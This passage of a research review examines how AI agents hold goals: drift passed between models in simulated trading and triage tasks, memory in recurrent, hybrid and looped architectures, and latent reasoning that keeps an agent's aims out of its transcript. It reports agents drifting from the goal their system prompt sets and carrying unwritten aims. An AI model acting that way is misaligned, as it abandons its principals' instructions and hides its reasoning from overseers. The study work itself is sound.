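If the goal doesn't survive the handover, the result is harder to interpret. The first model may have represented something that the second doesn't compute, or the second may give more weight to a different part of the same text. A goal held in the first model's cache would still survive a handover to another copy of that model. A handover to a different model can therefore show whether other models can read the goal from the text or whether only certain weights produce it from that text.

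When a conversation switches models, commercial services remove reasoning that the new model isn't allowed to use. OpenAI removes it when a developer switches to another model family or to a less capable model. On Anthropic's own service, a conversation keeps its reasoning when it moves up from Claude Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.1, but loses it in the other direction. A goal could therefore be lost in a switch because part of the text was removed.

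Menon and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiment, because the first model was GPT-4o mini, which doesn't write reasoning tokens. They took a 30-step run in which it had drifted away from maximising profits, and had each newer model continue for ten more steps. The system prompt still asked for profit. They measured drift at each step as

$$
GD_t=0.5-0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{system}}-B_{\text{misaligned}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)
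$$

where $B_{\text{system}}$ is the amount in stocks that suit the system prompt's goal, $B_{\text{misaligned}}$ is the amount in the others, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the whole budget. When the agent has invested everything, this is just the share of the money in the wrong stocks.

Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning, which had both been steady on their own, took on GPT-4o mini's drift and generally increased it. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it fully. In a harder version, with a 32-step temporary goal before the handover, only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to zero drift within ten steps.

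Some of this inherited drift comes from the portfolio the model takes over. Suppose a model takes over £100 million, of which £80 million is in the wrong stocks, and receives £10 million more at each step (these numbers are invented). If it puts all the new money into the right stocks but sells nothing, it still scores 0.4 for drift after ten steps. In the harder version, Menon and colleagues found that most models bought the right stocks but kept the old ones. They count this as drift because their prompt explicitly told the agent to use its whole budget, including what it already held. When they left that requirement out of the prompt, GPT-5-mini no longer recovered fully after the simpler handover. But the inherited portfolio can't explain why drift rose after Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash took over.

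A second simulation, of an agent ordering a queue of emergency patients, produced much less inherited drift. The system prompt told the agent to put insured patients first, while other messages urged it to order patients by how ill they were. After a handover from a drifted run, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues think this may be mainly because the choices were simpler. A badly ordered queue is also presumably easier to correct than a portfolio.

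Arike and colleagues had earlier made GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet continue each other's transcripts. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued Claude 3.5 Sonnet's transcripts than when it continued its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs of its own, but it sometimes did when it continued GPT-4o mini's. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, though they were in the same direction as the later results.

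Both studies show that drift can pass from one model to another through the text alone. The results for Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash favour the reconstruction account, because the record of earlier trades affected their behaviour more than an explicit statement of the goal did. GPT-5.1's behaviour was closer to what the text account predicts. However, a model that copied the pattern of earlier trades would look the same as one that inferred a goal from them.

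### Rewriting the goal

In another experiment by Menon and colleagues, each model continued its own transcript. After the agent had spent 15 steps maximising profits, the researchers changed the goal in the original system prompt to low emissions and ran ten more steps. The rest of the transcript contained no record of the edit, so the model read a history in which it had apparently pursued the wrong goal from the start.

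On the text account, the agent should switch goals, because the sentence stating its goal has changed. On the reconstruction account, it may well continue to pursue profit, because it has 15 steps of evidence that its job is to make money. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched. So the same weights could follow either the stated goal or the history, depending on whether the model reasoned first.

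The result is unusually clear-cut because the models nearly always pursued only one of the two goals. But the emails and news stories in the last ten steps argued for profit, so a model that kept to profit might have been responding to them rather than to its own history. Running the same ten steps without these messages would settle this. Menon and colleagues had also expected models to be especially likely to follow transcripts they had written themselves. Testing this would require a comparison with equally long transcripts written by another model.

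This experiment would be harder to run on the newest reasoning models. On GPT-6.2 and later, OpenAI's service discards any reasoning that comes after an edited message, and on recent Claude models the API request may fail. But OpenAI does let developers delete a whole message, so a researcher could still remove the user's request and see whether the model works out its goal from what is left.

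## Recurrent and state-space models

A recurrent network overwrites a single state at every token, using the rule $s_t=f(s_{t-1},x_t)$. If the weights and starting state are fixed, the text determines every later state, just as it determines a transformer's cache. So if a recurrent network can maintain a goal, the fact that a program could rebuild a transformer's cache from the text doesn't rule out that a transformer can too.

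A recurrent model also differs from a transformer in that its state stays the same size however long the text gets. Every token changes the same set of numbers, so there is no separate entry for "refundable" that a later step could look up. Each state depends on the one before, so the chain of dependent steps can be as long as the text, whereas a transformer's chain ends at its top layer unless the model writes tokens.

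*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares how much memory one layer needs for a text of 32,000 tokens. An ordinary attention layer needs 512 MiB, or 128 MiB if its heads share keys and values. The kind of recurrent layer used in the paper needs about 1 MiB, however long the text is.

### Linear updates

State-space models avoid most of the delay that made older recurrent networks slow to train. They do this by making the update linear in the state:

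$$
h_t=A_t h_{t-1}+B_t x_t
$$

The matrix $A_t$ sets how much of the old state carries over, and $B_t$ sets what the new token adds. Both can depend on the token, but neither depends on the state. Substituting the formula into itself gives

$$
h_t=\sum_{j=1}^{t}\left(A_t A_{t-1}\cdots A_{j+1}\right)B_j x_j
$$

A computer can group these matrix products in any way and work on the groups in parallel, much as a transformer can combine swaps of cups before computing where the ball is. The network still applies nonlinear functions between layers.

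S4 and Mamba are two well-known state-space models. In S4, the matrix $A$ is the same at every step. In Mamba, $A$ varies with the token, but it is diagonal, so each number in the state has its own multiplier and the numbers don't mix.

### A goal held in one number

Suppose the flight agent has a single setting, 1 for "refundable fares only" and 0 for "any fare", and the user can change it at any time. The text is a series of letters, each followed by a bit. After "w" (write) the bit is the new setting, after "i" (ignore) it is a distraction, and after "r" (read) it must repeat the current setting. So in

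w 1 i 0 w 0 i 1 w 1 i 0 i 0 r

the next token has to be 1. This is the flip-flop task, which Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, use to compare transformers with state-space models.

A recurrent layer can hold the setting in one number:

$$
h_t=a_t h_{t-1}+b_t
$$

When the user writes a new setting, $a_t$ is 0 and $b_t$ is the new bit, so the new bit replaces the old value. At every other token, $a_t$ is 1 and $b_t$ is 0, so the value stays the same. Multiplying by 1 introduces no rounding error, so the setting is preserved exactly no matter how many distractions follow.

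The bit arrives one token after the letter, so the layer also needs the preceding letter as input. A lower layer can supply it by replacing its state with each new letter and leaving the state unchanged at each bit. The upper layer then receives both the bit and the letter, which is enough to set $a_t$ and $b_t$. Sarrof and colleagues prove that a two-layer model of this kind handles flip-flop texts of any length with limited numerical precision.

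Attention has to find the last write instead. This is easy if the user sets the goal only once. With several writes, the head must give more weight to recent ones, since its weighted average otherwise ignores order. Suppose a head adds 10 to the score of every written bit and subtracts 0.1 for each token of distance (invented numbers). After 100 tokens, the last write gets no more weight than the latest distraction. If the head subtracts only 0.001 per token, it can reach back 10,000 tokens, but two writes 50 tokens apart now get almost equal weight, so the head outputs a blend of the old goal and the new one.

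This is a very simple head, and transformers can represent the task in principle. But the known ways of doing it don't automatically extend to longer texts, and Sarrof and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers struggled with longer texts. LSTMs, an older kind of recurrent network, learned the task well.

Real conversations are harder for a recurrent model because nothing marks a sentence as "write" or "ignore". Mozer and colleagues point out that a recurrent network filters information as it arrives, while a transformer can often wait to select what is relevant until it needs the information. If the user mentions in passing that her employer won't pay for flexible tickets, a recurrent model that treats the remark as chat may no longer have that information when fares come up.

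Some changes to a goal are harder than overwriting it. If the user says "switch the setting" without naming the new value, the model has to track whether the number of switches so far is odd or even. Sarrof and colleagues prove that Mamba with limited precision can't do this for texts of every length, because its multipliers are never negative.

The reason is easy to see for a single number. If the same "switch" token arrives repeatedly, the number gets the same multiplier $a$ and the same addition $b$ each time, so

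$$
h_{t+1}-h_t=a\,(h_t-h_{t-1})
$$

When $a$ isn't negative, successive changes never reverse direction, so the number can't alternate. With $a=-1$ and $b=0$, the number goes 1, −1, 1, −1, as the task requires. Models with non-negative multipliers can handle a task with a finite number of states if and only if it doesn't require counting in cycles.

### Remembering the wording

One number is enough for "refundable or not", but the user asked for the cheapest refundable flight from London to Lisbon on 12 May. To keep details like these, many recent recurrent layers use a matrix as their state. In the simplest version, the layer stores a value $v_i$ under a key $k_i$ by adding the product $v_i k_i^{T}$ to the matrix, and it looks something up by multiplying the matrix by a query $q$:

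$$
S=\sum_i v_i k_i^{T},\qquad Sq=\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\cdot q)
$$

If the keys are perpendicular and have length 1, the query $k_j$ returns exactly $v_j$. Otherwise, it also returns part of every value whose key overlaps with $k_j$. In Olmo Hybrid, which Merrill, Li and colleagues trained, each key in these layers has 96 numbers, so a head can have at most 96 perpendicular keys. If a head stores more than 96 items, some must interfere unless the layer erases others. Attention avoids this because it keeps each token's value separate.

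The state of one such layer has 552,960 numbers, or nearly nine million bits at 16 bits each, while the flight request takes only a few hundred bits. But the request has to share the state with the rest of the conversation, and the layer has to store the request in a form that a later query can pick out.

Merrill, Li and colleagues trained a transformer, a recurrent model and a hybrid of the two to look up one bit in a list. The recurrent model became less accurate as the list grew, while the other two stayed perfectly accurate. No amount of training could fix this entirely, because the recurrent model's state has a fixed size and can't distinguish between an unlimited number of lists.

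### The "illusion of state"

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) argues that S4, Mamba and similar models are no better than transformers at the hardest tasks that involve following a changing situation, even though they update a state at every step.

Their proof uses two classes of problem, TC⁰ and NC¹, which describe how far a circuit of logic gates can solve a problem in parallel. For a problem in TC⁰, circuits with some fixed depth, or number of levels, are enough for inputs of any length. The circuits can get wider as the input grows, and their gates can count how many of their inputs are on. For a problem in NC¹, each gate takes at most two inputs and the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the input adds only a fixed number of levels. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most researchers believe NC¹ contains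 more, but nobody has proved it.

The standard example of a problem believed to need the extra depth is following five balls through a series of swaps and saying where one of them ends up. With four balls or fewer, the problem breaks down into a few stages of counting in cycles, such as odd and even, which a circuit of fixed depth can do. This breakdown doesn't work with five balls. An ordinary recurrent network can still solve the problem, because it can hold the current arrangement in its state and update it with each swap.

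S4 can't do this because its matrix is the same at every step. The product $A_t\cdots A_{j+1}$ is $A$ multiplied by itself, which depends on how many tokens came after token $j$ but not on what they were. In Mamba the product does depend on those tokens, but each entry is a product of ordinary numbers, so the order of the factors doesn't matter. The result of a series of swaps does depend on their order. If a ball starts under the left of three cups, swapping left and middle and then middle and right takes it to the right. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order takes it to the middle.

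Order can still affect the state through the added terms and the nonlinear functions between layers, so the proof needs more than this. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal complete it by showing that a circuit of fixed depth can compute each layer of these models. The whole model is therefore in TC⁰, like a transformer. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, no fixed number of layers can follow the five balls for every length of text.

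They describe two ways to remove the limit. A designer can apply a nonlinear function at every update, which makes the layer an ordinary recurrent network but sacrifices parallel training. Or the designer can let the whole matrix $A_t$ depend on the token, instead of only its diagonal. A swap is then a matrix such as

$$
\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}x\\y\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}y\\x\end{pmatrix}
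$$

and a series of swaps is the product of their matrices in the right order, which a computer can still calculate in groups.

In their experiments, one layer of either kind was enough to track rearrangements of five objects at every length they tried. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer, though S4 and Mamba often needed fewer than the transformer. The same was true of an easier task that is in TC⁰, so the theory doesn't explain all of the difficulty, and some of it may come from training.

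"Illusion" seems too strong a word for goals. A Mamba-style model has a state that affects what it writes next, and the flip-flop proof shows that the state can hold a setting indefinitely. The model cannot make certain kinds of update, but a goal that a user revises now and then is much more like the flip-flop task than like following five balls. As with transformers, the limit concerns models of fixed depth on texts of unbounded length.

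### Mixing attention and recurrence

Recent models combine the two kinds of layer. In Olmo Hybrid, a model from the Allen Institute for AI with seven billion parameters, three out of every four layers are recurrent and the fourth uses attention. The recurrent layers are a version of Gated DeltaNet, whose update is

$$
S_t=\alpha_t\,S_{t-1}\left(I-2\beta_t k_t k_t^{T}\right)+v_t k_t^{T}
$$

Here $\alpha_t$ makes the old contents fade, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the layer changes what it has stored along the direction of $k_t$. Both are between 0 and 1.

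The 2 is a small addition with a large effect. Suppose the state holds two items, the key is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, and $\beta_t$ is as good as 1. Without the 2, the bracket is

$$
I-k_tk_t^{T}=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}
$$

which replaces both items with their average, and no later step can recover which was which. With the 2, the bracket is the swap matrix from the previous section. The layer can now also reverse the sign of a stored value, which the "switch the setting" task requires.

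Merrill, Li and colleagues note that Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear, two other hybrid families, use related layers without the 2. So we can't tell from the label "hybrid" alone whether a model's recurrent layers can track this kind of change.

Some tasks need both recurrent and attention layers. Suppose an agent has a long list of fares and five labels that point to entries in it, such as "current choice" and "backup". The user swaps the labels many times and then asks for the price of the current choice. The model has to follow the swaps and then look up an exact entry. Merrill, Li and colleagues prove that a hybrid model can do this whether its recurrent layers are below or above attention. A purely recurrent model can't do it for every length, and neither can a transformer if NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. Merrill, Li and colleagues also trained small models on a version of the task, and only the hybrid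 stayed accurate as the lists and the series of swaps grew.

It is less clear how much this helps with ordinary text. Olmo Hybrid needed 49% fewer training tokens than Olmo 3, a comparable transformer, to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On RULER, a test of long inputs, it scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. But more than half of that difference came from a different method of adapting the model to long texts. With Olmo 3's method it scored 76.9, and at 4,000 tokens Olmo 3 did slightly better.

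### Where a hybrid keeps its instructions

A hybrid has an attention cache and a recurrent state, and a researcher can remove either one. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) removed one or the other after the model had processed an instruction but before it processed the user's question. The instruction could be "Answer only in French" or a description of a persona such as a pirate. In a separate test, a small dictionary took the place of the instruction, and the model had to answer the question with one of its entries.

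The table shows the models' scores out of 100 with only one of the two stores left.

| Model | Look-up, cache only | Look-up, state only | Language, cache only | Language, state only | Persona, cache only | Persona, state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89 | 0 | 1 | 70 | 14 | 49 |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | 99 | 0 | 1 | 72 | 8 | 94 |
| Falcon-H1 7B | 99 | 0 | 5 | 61 | 29 | 25 |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 85 | 0 | 25 | 41 | 33 | 18 |

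In all four models, looking up an entry depended on the attention cache. Following the language instruction depended mostly on the recurrent state, though much less so in the larger Falcon model. Maintaining the persona also depended mostly on the recurrent state in the Qwen and Olmo models, but not in the two Falcon models.

With only the cache left, Qwen3.5-9B could name the requested language 90% of the time but answered ordinary questions in that language only 1% of the time. An agent can therefore state its goal correctly even when it is missing the part of its memory that normally makes it act on that goal.

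Deleting half of a model's memory puts it in a state that never occurred in training, so some of these failures may come from that unfamiliar state rather than from the missing information. Afendulev and colleagues addressed this by combining the attention cache from one text with the recurrent state from another, which had a different dictionary and a different language instruction. Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B always took the dictionary entry from the first text and the language from the second. Olmo Hybrid did so about 95% of the time and Falcon-H1 34B about 72%. This is stronger evidence than the deletions because both halves came from normal runs.

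Experiments like these can also go wrong without warning. Much of the public software for hybrid models ignores a restored recurrent state when processing several tokens at once. In one model, Afendulev and colleagues found that restoring the state made no difference until they fed in the question one token at a time. A researcher who missed this would have concluded that the state contained nothing useful.

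An instruction about which language to answer in is also much broader than a flight request. Another test suggests that the recurrent state may keep details poorly. Qwen3.5-4B read a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", then had to say whether "sleep" had been in it. With only its recurrent state, it wrongly answered "yes" for 87% of such lists, compared with 10% when the word was unrelated to the list. The state had kept the subject of the list but not which words were in it. For the flight agent, it might keep that this is a travel booking but not whether the date was 12 May or 21 May.

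### What a fragment of the state reveals

Afendulev and colleagues tested their models straight after the instruction, but Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, looked at what remains after the conversation has moved on. They wrote histories for imaginary people, each containing private facts and rules for responding to commands such as "VERIFY". They trained simple classifiers to predict the facts and rules from a small part of the recurrent state.

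A classifier given 0.174% of Qwen3.5-2B's state was right 84% to 89% of the time about which of four private conditions a new person had. It was right 35% to 50% of the time about the rule for each of three commands, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. A similar fragment of the state of a smaller model, Granite-4.0-H-350M, was enough to identify the response rule every time.

These classifiers choose between a few known options and do not recover the wording. They can also detect information a person never stated. Fu and colleagues estimated the ages of 300 fictional authors from their comments with an average error of 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the middle age.

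After 24 further turns on public subjects, a classifier trained at the start still identified the private condition 42% of the time and the response rule 45% of the time. On matched conversations without the original secrets, it scored 21% and 26%. The drop from its initial accuracy could mean that the state had lost information, or only that the state now held it in a form the classifier couldn't decode.

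It is also unclear how much of this information the recurrent state preserved by itself. Qwen3.5-2B has six attention layers, which could read the original facts and rules from the cache throughout the conversation. The recurrent layers above them could therefore have received the information again at later tokens. Repeating the experiment with the original cache entries removed after the first turn would show how much the recurrent state preserves without them.

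Fu and colleagues also tested whether the information affects what the model does. They took pairs of conversations that differed only in the private history, including the rule for "VERIFY". They copied the recurrent state from the first conversation into the second and kept the second's attention cache. The score of the first conversation's response rose relative to the second's in all 384 pairs. The average rise multiplied the odds of the first response over the second by about six. This factor was nearly ten with no public turns in between and about five after 24 turns.

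A change in the odds doesn't always change the reply, and the attention cache still contained the other rule. But the result shows that a response rule can keep influencing the model through its recurrent state long after the user has changed the subject.

### Plans in a puzzle-playing network

The clearest evidence of a plan in a recurrent state comes from a small network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network with about 1.3 million parameters that updates its state three times for each move.

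They then trained linear classifiers to read from the state which way a box would next leave each square. These predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. To test whether the network used this information, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the state so that the classifier gave a different direction. The box then moved in the new direction 49.3% of the time. The success rate was 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without causing an obvious dead end. Editing the player's predicted movements had a much smaller effect, at 7.1%.

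*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines the same kind of network in more detail and finds that many parts of its state directly represent a tendency to move in a particular direction, either soon or later.

The network sees the whole board at every step, so it could in principle work out its plan again each time. But when it saw the same board repeatedly and couldn't move, its plan became longer and more accurate. The input hadn't changed, so the improvement must have come from what the state carried over. Six such steps at the start raised the success rate by 4.7%. The network also sometimes walks in circles before making a push it can't undo, and its plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times.

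The evidence for memory is the improvement while the board stays the same. A readable plan isn't enough to show that a network has a memory, because Taufeeque and colleagues also report one in a ResNet, which processes each board separately.

The plan also has some of the stability that Bratman expects of an intention. When two plans were equally good, editing the state could lock the network into one of them. When the researchers pushed the network towards a worse plan and then stopped, it usually switched to a better one. They found little sign that the network compares complete plans and picks the best, but they have low confidence in this conclusion.

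These plans all serve a goal that never changes. Every level requires the boxes to end up on the targets, so training could have built that goal into the weights. The experiments don't show the network taking on a new goal and keeping it in its state, as the flight agent must.

### The flight agent's five tests again

If a purely recurrent model were choosing the fare at step 40, rebuilding its memory from the same text would still reveal nothing about the goal, but the program would need all the text from the first token onward. Fu and colleagues point out that a service can keep using a recurrent state after the early text has left the model's input. If the service then rebuilds the state from the remaining text, it may lose a goal that the old state still held.

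If someone changed the request in the log but kept the old state, the model would stay with the £131 fare as before, because it never rereads the log.

The test that replaces the stored vectors for the user's request changes most, because a purely recurrent model has no such vectors at step 40. Their absence also rules out the precise form of the text account, in which the choice depends on vectors at the sentence's own tokens. A researcher could copy the whole state from another run, but this would also replace the passenger's name, the seat and everything else, so the two runs would have to match in every respect except the request. Alternatively, the researcher could find the direction in the state that represents the goal and edit only that, as Taufeeque and colleagues did with box movements.

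In a hybrid, the researcher could replace the attention cache and the recurrent state separately. If a new recurrent state were enough to make the agent choose the £89 fare, that would support the vector account. If the choice followed the cached entries for the user's sentence, that would support the text account. Judging by Afendulev and colleagues' results, the answer could vary between parts of the same goal, with the recurrent state guiding the general task and the cache supplying the date.

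Another model can still continue from the transcript, but it can also continue from the memory alone. *LatentPort* (2026) describes passing the stored state of a four-billion-parameter hybrid to a nine-billion-parameter one, which then continues without reading the earlier text. The larger model used information specific to the document, and some of the benefit went beyond what the attention cache provided. The experiment doesn't establish that the recurrent matrices carried that information. It didn't test goals, but the same method could show whether an agent's goal transfers with its state.

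A recurrent model's state has no separate entry for the user's request, so deleting the message doesn't remove the request from the state. If the user deletes the message to cancel her request, the service has to restore a state it saved before that message or process the remaining text again. Once the state is rebuilt without the request, the model has the same evidence as a transformer would after the deletion: dozens of earlier searches with the refundable box ticked.

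The reconstruction account changes too. A transformer that infers its goal from the whole transcript can go back to any earlier piece of evidence. A recurrent model can only revise its last estimate:

$$
G_t=f(G_{t-1},x_t)
$$

A recurrent or state-space model maintains a goal and infers it again at each step through the same process. If the model gave too little weight to the word "refundable" in the user's message, the next forty steps may help it correct the mistake, but it can't reread the word.

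## Feeding internal vectors back in without writing them as text

A purely recurrent model can't reread the user's request. An ordinary transformer can, but it can return a deep layer's result to its shallow layers only by writing a token. Some designs keep attention, so a later step can still look up "refundable", and also feed internal vectors back into the network. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times for each token. Latent reasoning uses the last layer's vector as the next input. Block recurrence passes a set of vectors from one stretch of text to the next.

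### Running the same layers again

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, introduced Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters. It predicts a token in four stages:

1. Two opening layers process the text once.
2. A block of four layers takes in their output along with a second set of vectors, which starts as random numbers.
3. The block's output replaces the second set of vectors, and the same four layers run again with the same weights.
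4. After a chosen number of rounds, two closing layers turn the result into next-token probabilities.

For $p$ opening layers, a block of $k$ layers that runs $d$ times, and $l$ closing layers, *LoopCD* (2026) distinguishes the layers a model stores from those it computes:

$$
\text{stored}=p+k+l,\qquad \text{computed}=p+kd+l
$$

Huginn stores 8 layers but computes 132 when it runs for 32 rounds. According to The Decoder's *Huginn*, the number of rounds varied randomly from 1 to 64 during training, so whoever runs the finished model can choose how many to use. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, notes that Huginn's HellaSwag score mostly stops improving after about eight rounds, while maths and programming problems benefit from more.

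The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* describes a similar split in a newer model with 12 layers and about 200 million parameters, in which each layer could run up to three times. The model scored 22% higher on maths than the same model without loops, and 6.4% higher than a 36-layer model that used as much computation. Its scores on everyday knowledge hardly improved, which makes sense because repeating a layer adds computation but no room to store facts.

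At larger scale, the saving in computation looks modest. Raschka describes SMELT, a September 2026 study of models with up to 54 billion parameters. It estimates that looping reduces the training computation needed for a given prediction error by 6.8% to 18%. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*, gives a much larger saving in computing power, 50% to 90%. That sounds more like the saving in parameters than in computation. *Looped World Models* (2026) credits ByteDance's looped model Ouro with two to three times the usual efficiency per parameter.

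### Why looping doesn't remove the depth limit

The rounds share weights but not cache entries. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that runs all 22 of its layers twice, needs as large a cache as a model with 44 separate layers, according to Raschka. At a new token, each round attends to what that same round stored at earlier tokens. Information therefore flows as it would in an ordinary 44-layer transformer whose upper half repeats the weights of its lower half.

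A result from the second round at one token therefore can't reach the first round at the next. Mozer and colleagues conclude that the state still moves to a higher layer with every update and eventually runs out of layers, however many rounds the designer adds. More rounds allow longer texts. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, four more layers are enough each time the text doubles in length, which a looped model could get by running a four-layer block once more. But the number of rounds would have to keep growing with the text.

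A designer could remove the limit by letting the first round at each new token read what the last round stored at earlier tokens, but this would prevent parallel training.

### Using the last vector as the next input

Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). The model reads a question as ordinary tokens and then switches to a latent mode:

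1. The program takes the final layer's vector at the last position, but doesn't convert it into probabilities or draw a token.
2. It feeds that vector into layer 1 at the next position, where a token's embedding would normally go.
3. The vector passes through all the layers, which store keys and values for it, and the last layer produces a new vector for the position after that.
4. After a number of these steps, the model leaves latent mode and writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

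If the question ends at position $i$, the inputs up to a later latent position $t$ are

$$
E_t=[\,e(x_1),\dots,e(x_i),\,h_i,\,h_{i+1},\dots,h_{t-1}\,]
$$

where $e(x)$ is a token's embedding and $h_j$ is the final-layer vector at position $j$.

Each of these vectors enters at the bottom of the network, so later positions can read it in all their layers. With $k$ latent steps after the question, a model with $L$ layers can have a chain of $(k+1)L$ layers, the same as if it had written $k$ reasoning tokens. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) points out that a vector can also carry information that a token leaves out. In the cup example, a latent step could pass on both the 60% chance of "middle" and the 40% chance of "left".

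*MIRAGE* (2026), which adapts Coconut for agents on mobile devices, formally describes how Coconut is trained. Training starts with worked examples whose reasoning is written in $M$ chunks. At stage $m$, vectors replace the first $m$ chunks, and the model is trained only on its errors in predicting the remaining text. By the last stage, only the final answer or action is left as text. The vectors are therefore trained to help the model predict the text that follows, and they need not mean the same as the words they replaced.

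How much the vectors contribute is also uncertain. *The Weight of Silence*, which studies latent reasoning in chess, argues that the weights matter more than the latent scratchpad.

*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes two successors. In Soft Thinking, the program feeds in an average of token embeddings, weighted by each token's probability. In the cup example, the next input would be $0.6\,e(\text{middle})+0.4\,e(\text{left})$. In SoftCoT, a small assistant model produces the vectors, and a trained map converts them into a form the main model can use.

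The full-bandwidth transformer, an August 2026 design that Raschka covers, both writes tokens and feeds vectors back. The program draws a token as usual, then a learned gate combines the token's embedding with the previous position's final vector to make the next input. In a one-billion-parameter base model, this shortened the written reasoning on MATH500, a set of maths problems, without lowering accuracy, but the effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions.

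### Passing a state between blocks

*Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) describes an older design that divides a text into blocks and handles them in order:

1. The tokens in a block go through the network in parallel, and can draw on one another and on a fixed number of state vectors.
2. The network updates the state vectors from the block's tokens, and a gate controls how much of their old content remains.
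3. The updated state vectors go on to the next block.

This model could retain information over 60,000 tokens or more. The state doesn't have to move up a layer from one block to the next, so the chain of updates can be as long as the number of blocks. Within a block, the usual depth limit applies. *Block-State Transformers* (2023) replaces the block-by-block step with a state-space model, which makes training parallel again but brings back the limits of linear updates.

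BDH-CQ, a recent model from Pathway, combines a recurrent memory with latent reasoning. It updates the memory as it reads examples of a puzzle, then computes repeatedly on internal vectors before it produces an answer. According to *Una nueva IA razona sin palabras y necesita muchos menos recursos* (Piacente, 2026), the model has 150 million parameters and solved 29.5% of 400 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, with two attempts at each. Pathway's researchers put the cost at $0.0007 per puzzle. The model did well on fairly simple transformations, but its results were uneven.

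### Sorting the designs

Mozer and colleagues classify recurrent transformers by whether recurrence runs through the layers ("depth"), along the text ("step"), or both. They also count how many input tokens the model takes in per recurrent step. The table applies their scheme to the designs above, along with Mamba and their own design, Recirculation. Each time a new token arrives, Recirculation feeds vectors from a deep layer at earlier positions back into a shallow one.

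| Design | Direction | Input tokens per recurrent step | Removes the depth limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped transformer | Depth | More than one | No |
| Recirculation | Depth | One | Yes |
| Block-recurrent transformer | Step | More than one | Between blocks only |
| Mamba | Step | One | No |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | Both | One | Yes |
| Coconut | Both | Fewer than one | Yes, with enough latent steps |

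In training, each round of a looped transformer processes a whole passage at once, so the model takes in more than one token per recurrent step. For the same reason, it still has the depth limit, which Recirculation avoids even though it runs in the same direction. Mozer and colleagues argue that a model can follow every kind of state through a text of any length only if its training processes the text in order. Some kinds of update can avoid this requirement. For example, Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers train in parallel and can still follow swaps.

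### Which widely used models do this?

The clearest case among large models is GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Z.ai. kv.by's *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* reports that the model, which Z.ai adapted from the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5, runs a block of 28 layers twice. Z.ai claims that GLM-5.4 matches models with two to three trillion parameters, but kv.by found no independent tests.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may be another. The Information, a technology publication, reported in early September 2026 that Astra uses looping. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" but didn't deny it. In a statement Raschka reproduces, Pachocki said the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. An ordinary model with more layers could also fit that description, though Raschka thinks some looping is highly likely.

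Both cases concern looping in depth. Kahn writes that a looped model's final answer is its only output in natural language, but Raschka points out that the loops run between tokens and don't prevent a model from writing out its reasoning. None of these reports describes a widely used model that replaces its written reasoning with vectors, as Coconut does.

### An aim that never reaches the transcript

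Suppose the flight agent used Coconut's method between tool calls. After one search it might decide to avoid airlines with vague refund terms, and ten searches later it might drop that aim because too few flights were left. The vectors could carry both the aim and the later change to it, since each new vector can depend on all the earlier ones. The transcript would show only the searches and their results.

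The text would still determine the agent's aims, even though one premise of the argument for this no longer holds, because the vector that enters layer 1 at a latent position doesn't depend only on a token there. The first vector the program feeds back is a function of the text, the next is a function of the text and the first vector, and so on. Under the definition in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), chance can enter only when the model converts its final vectors into tokens. So anyone who has the weights, the text and the number of latent steps at each point can recompute the vectors. Rounding errors might cause more trouble than usual, because feeding a vector back passes on small differences that drawing a token would often remove.

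Noise would change this. A designer might add a random vector $\varepsilon_j$ at each latent step so that separate runs explore different ideas. The cache would then be

$$
\text{cache}_t=C(x_1,\dots,x_t,\ \varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_k)
$$

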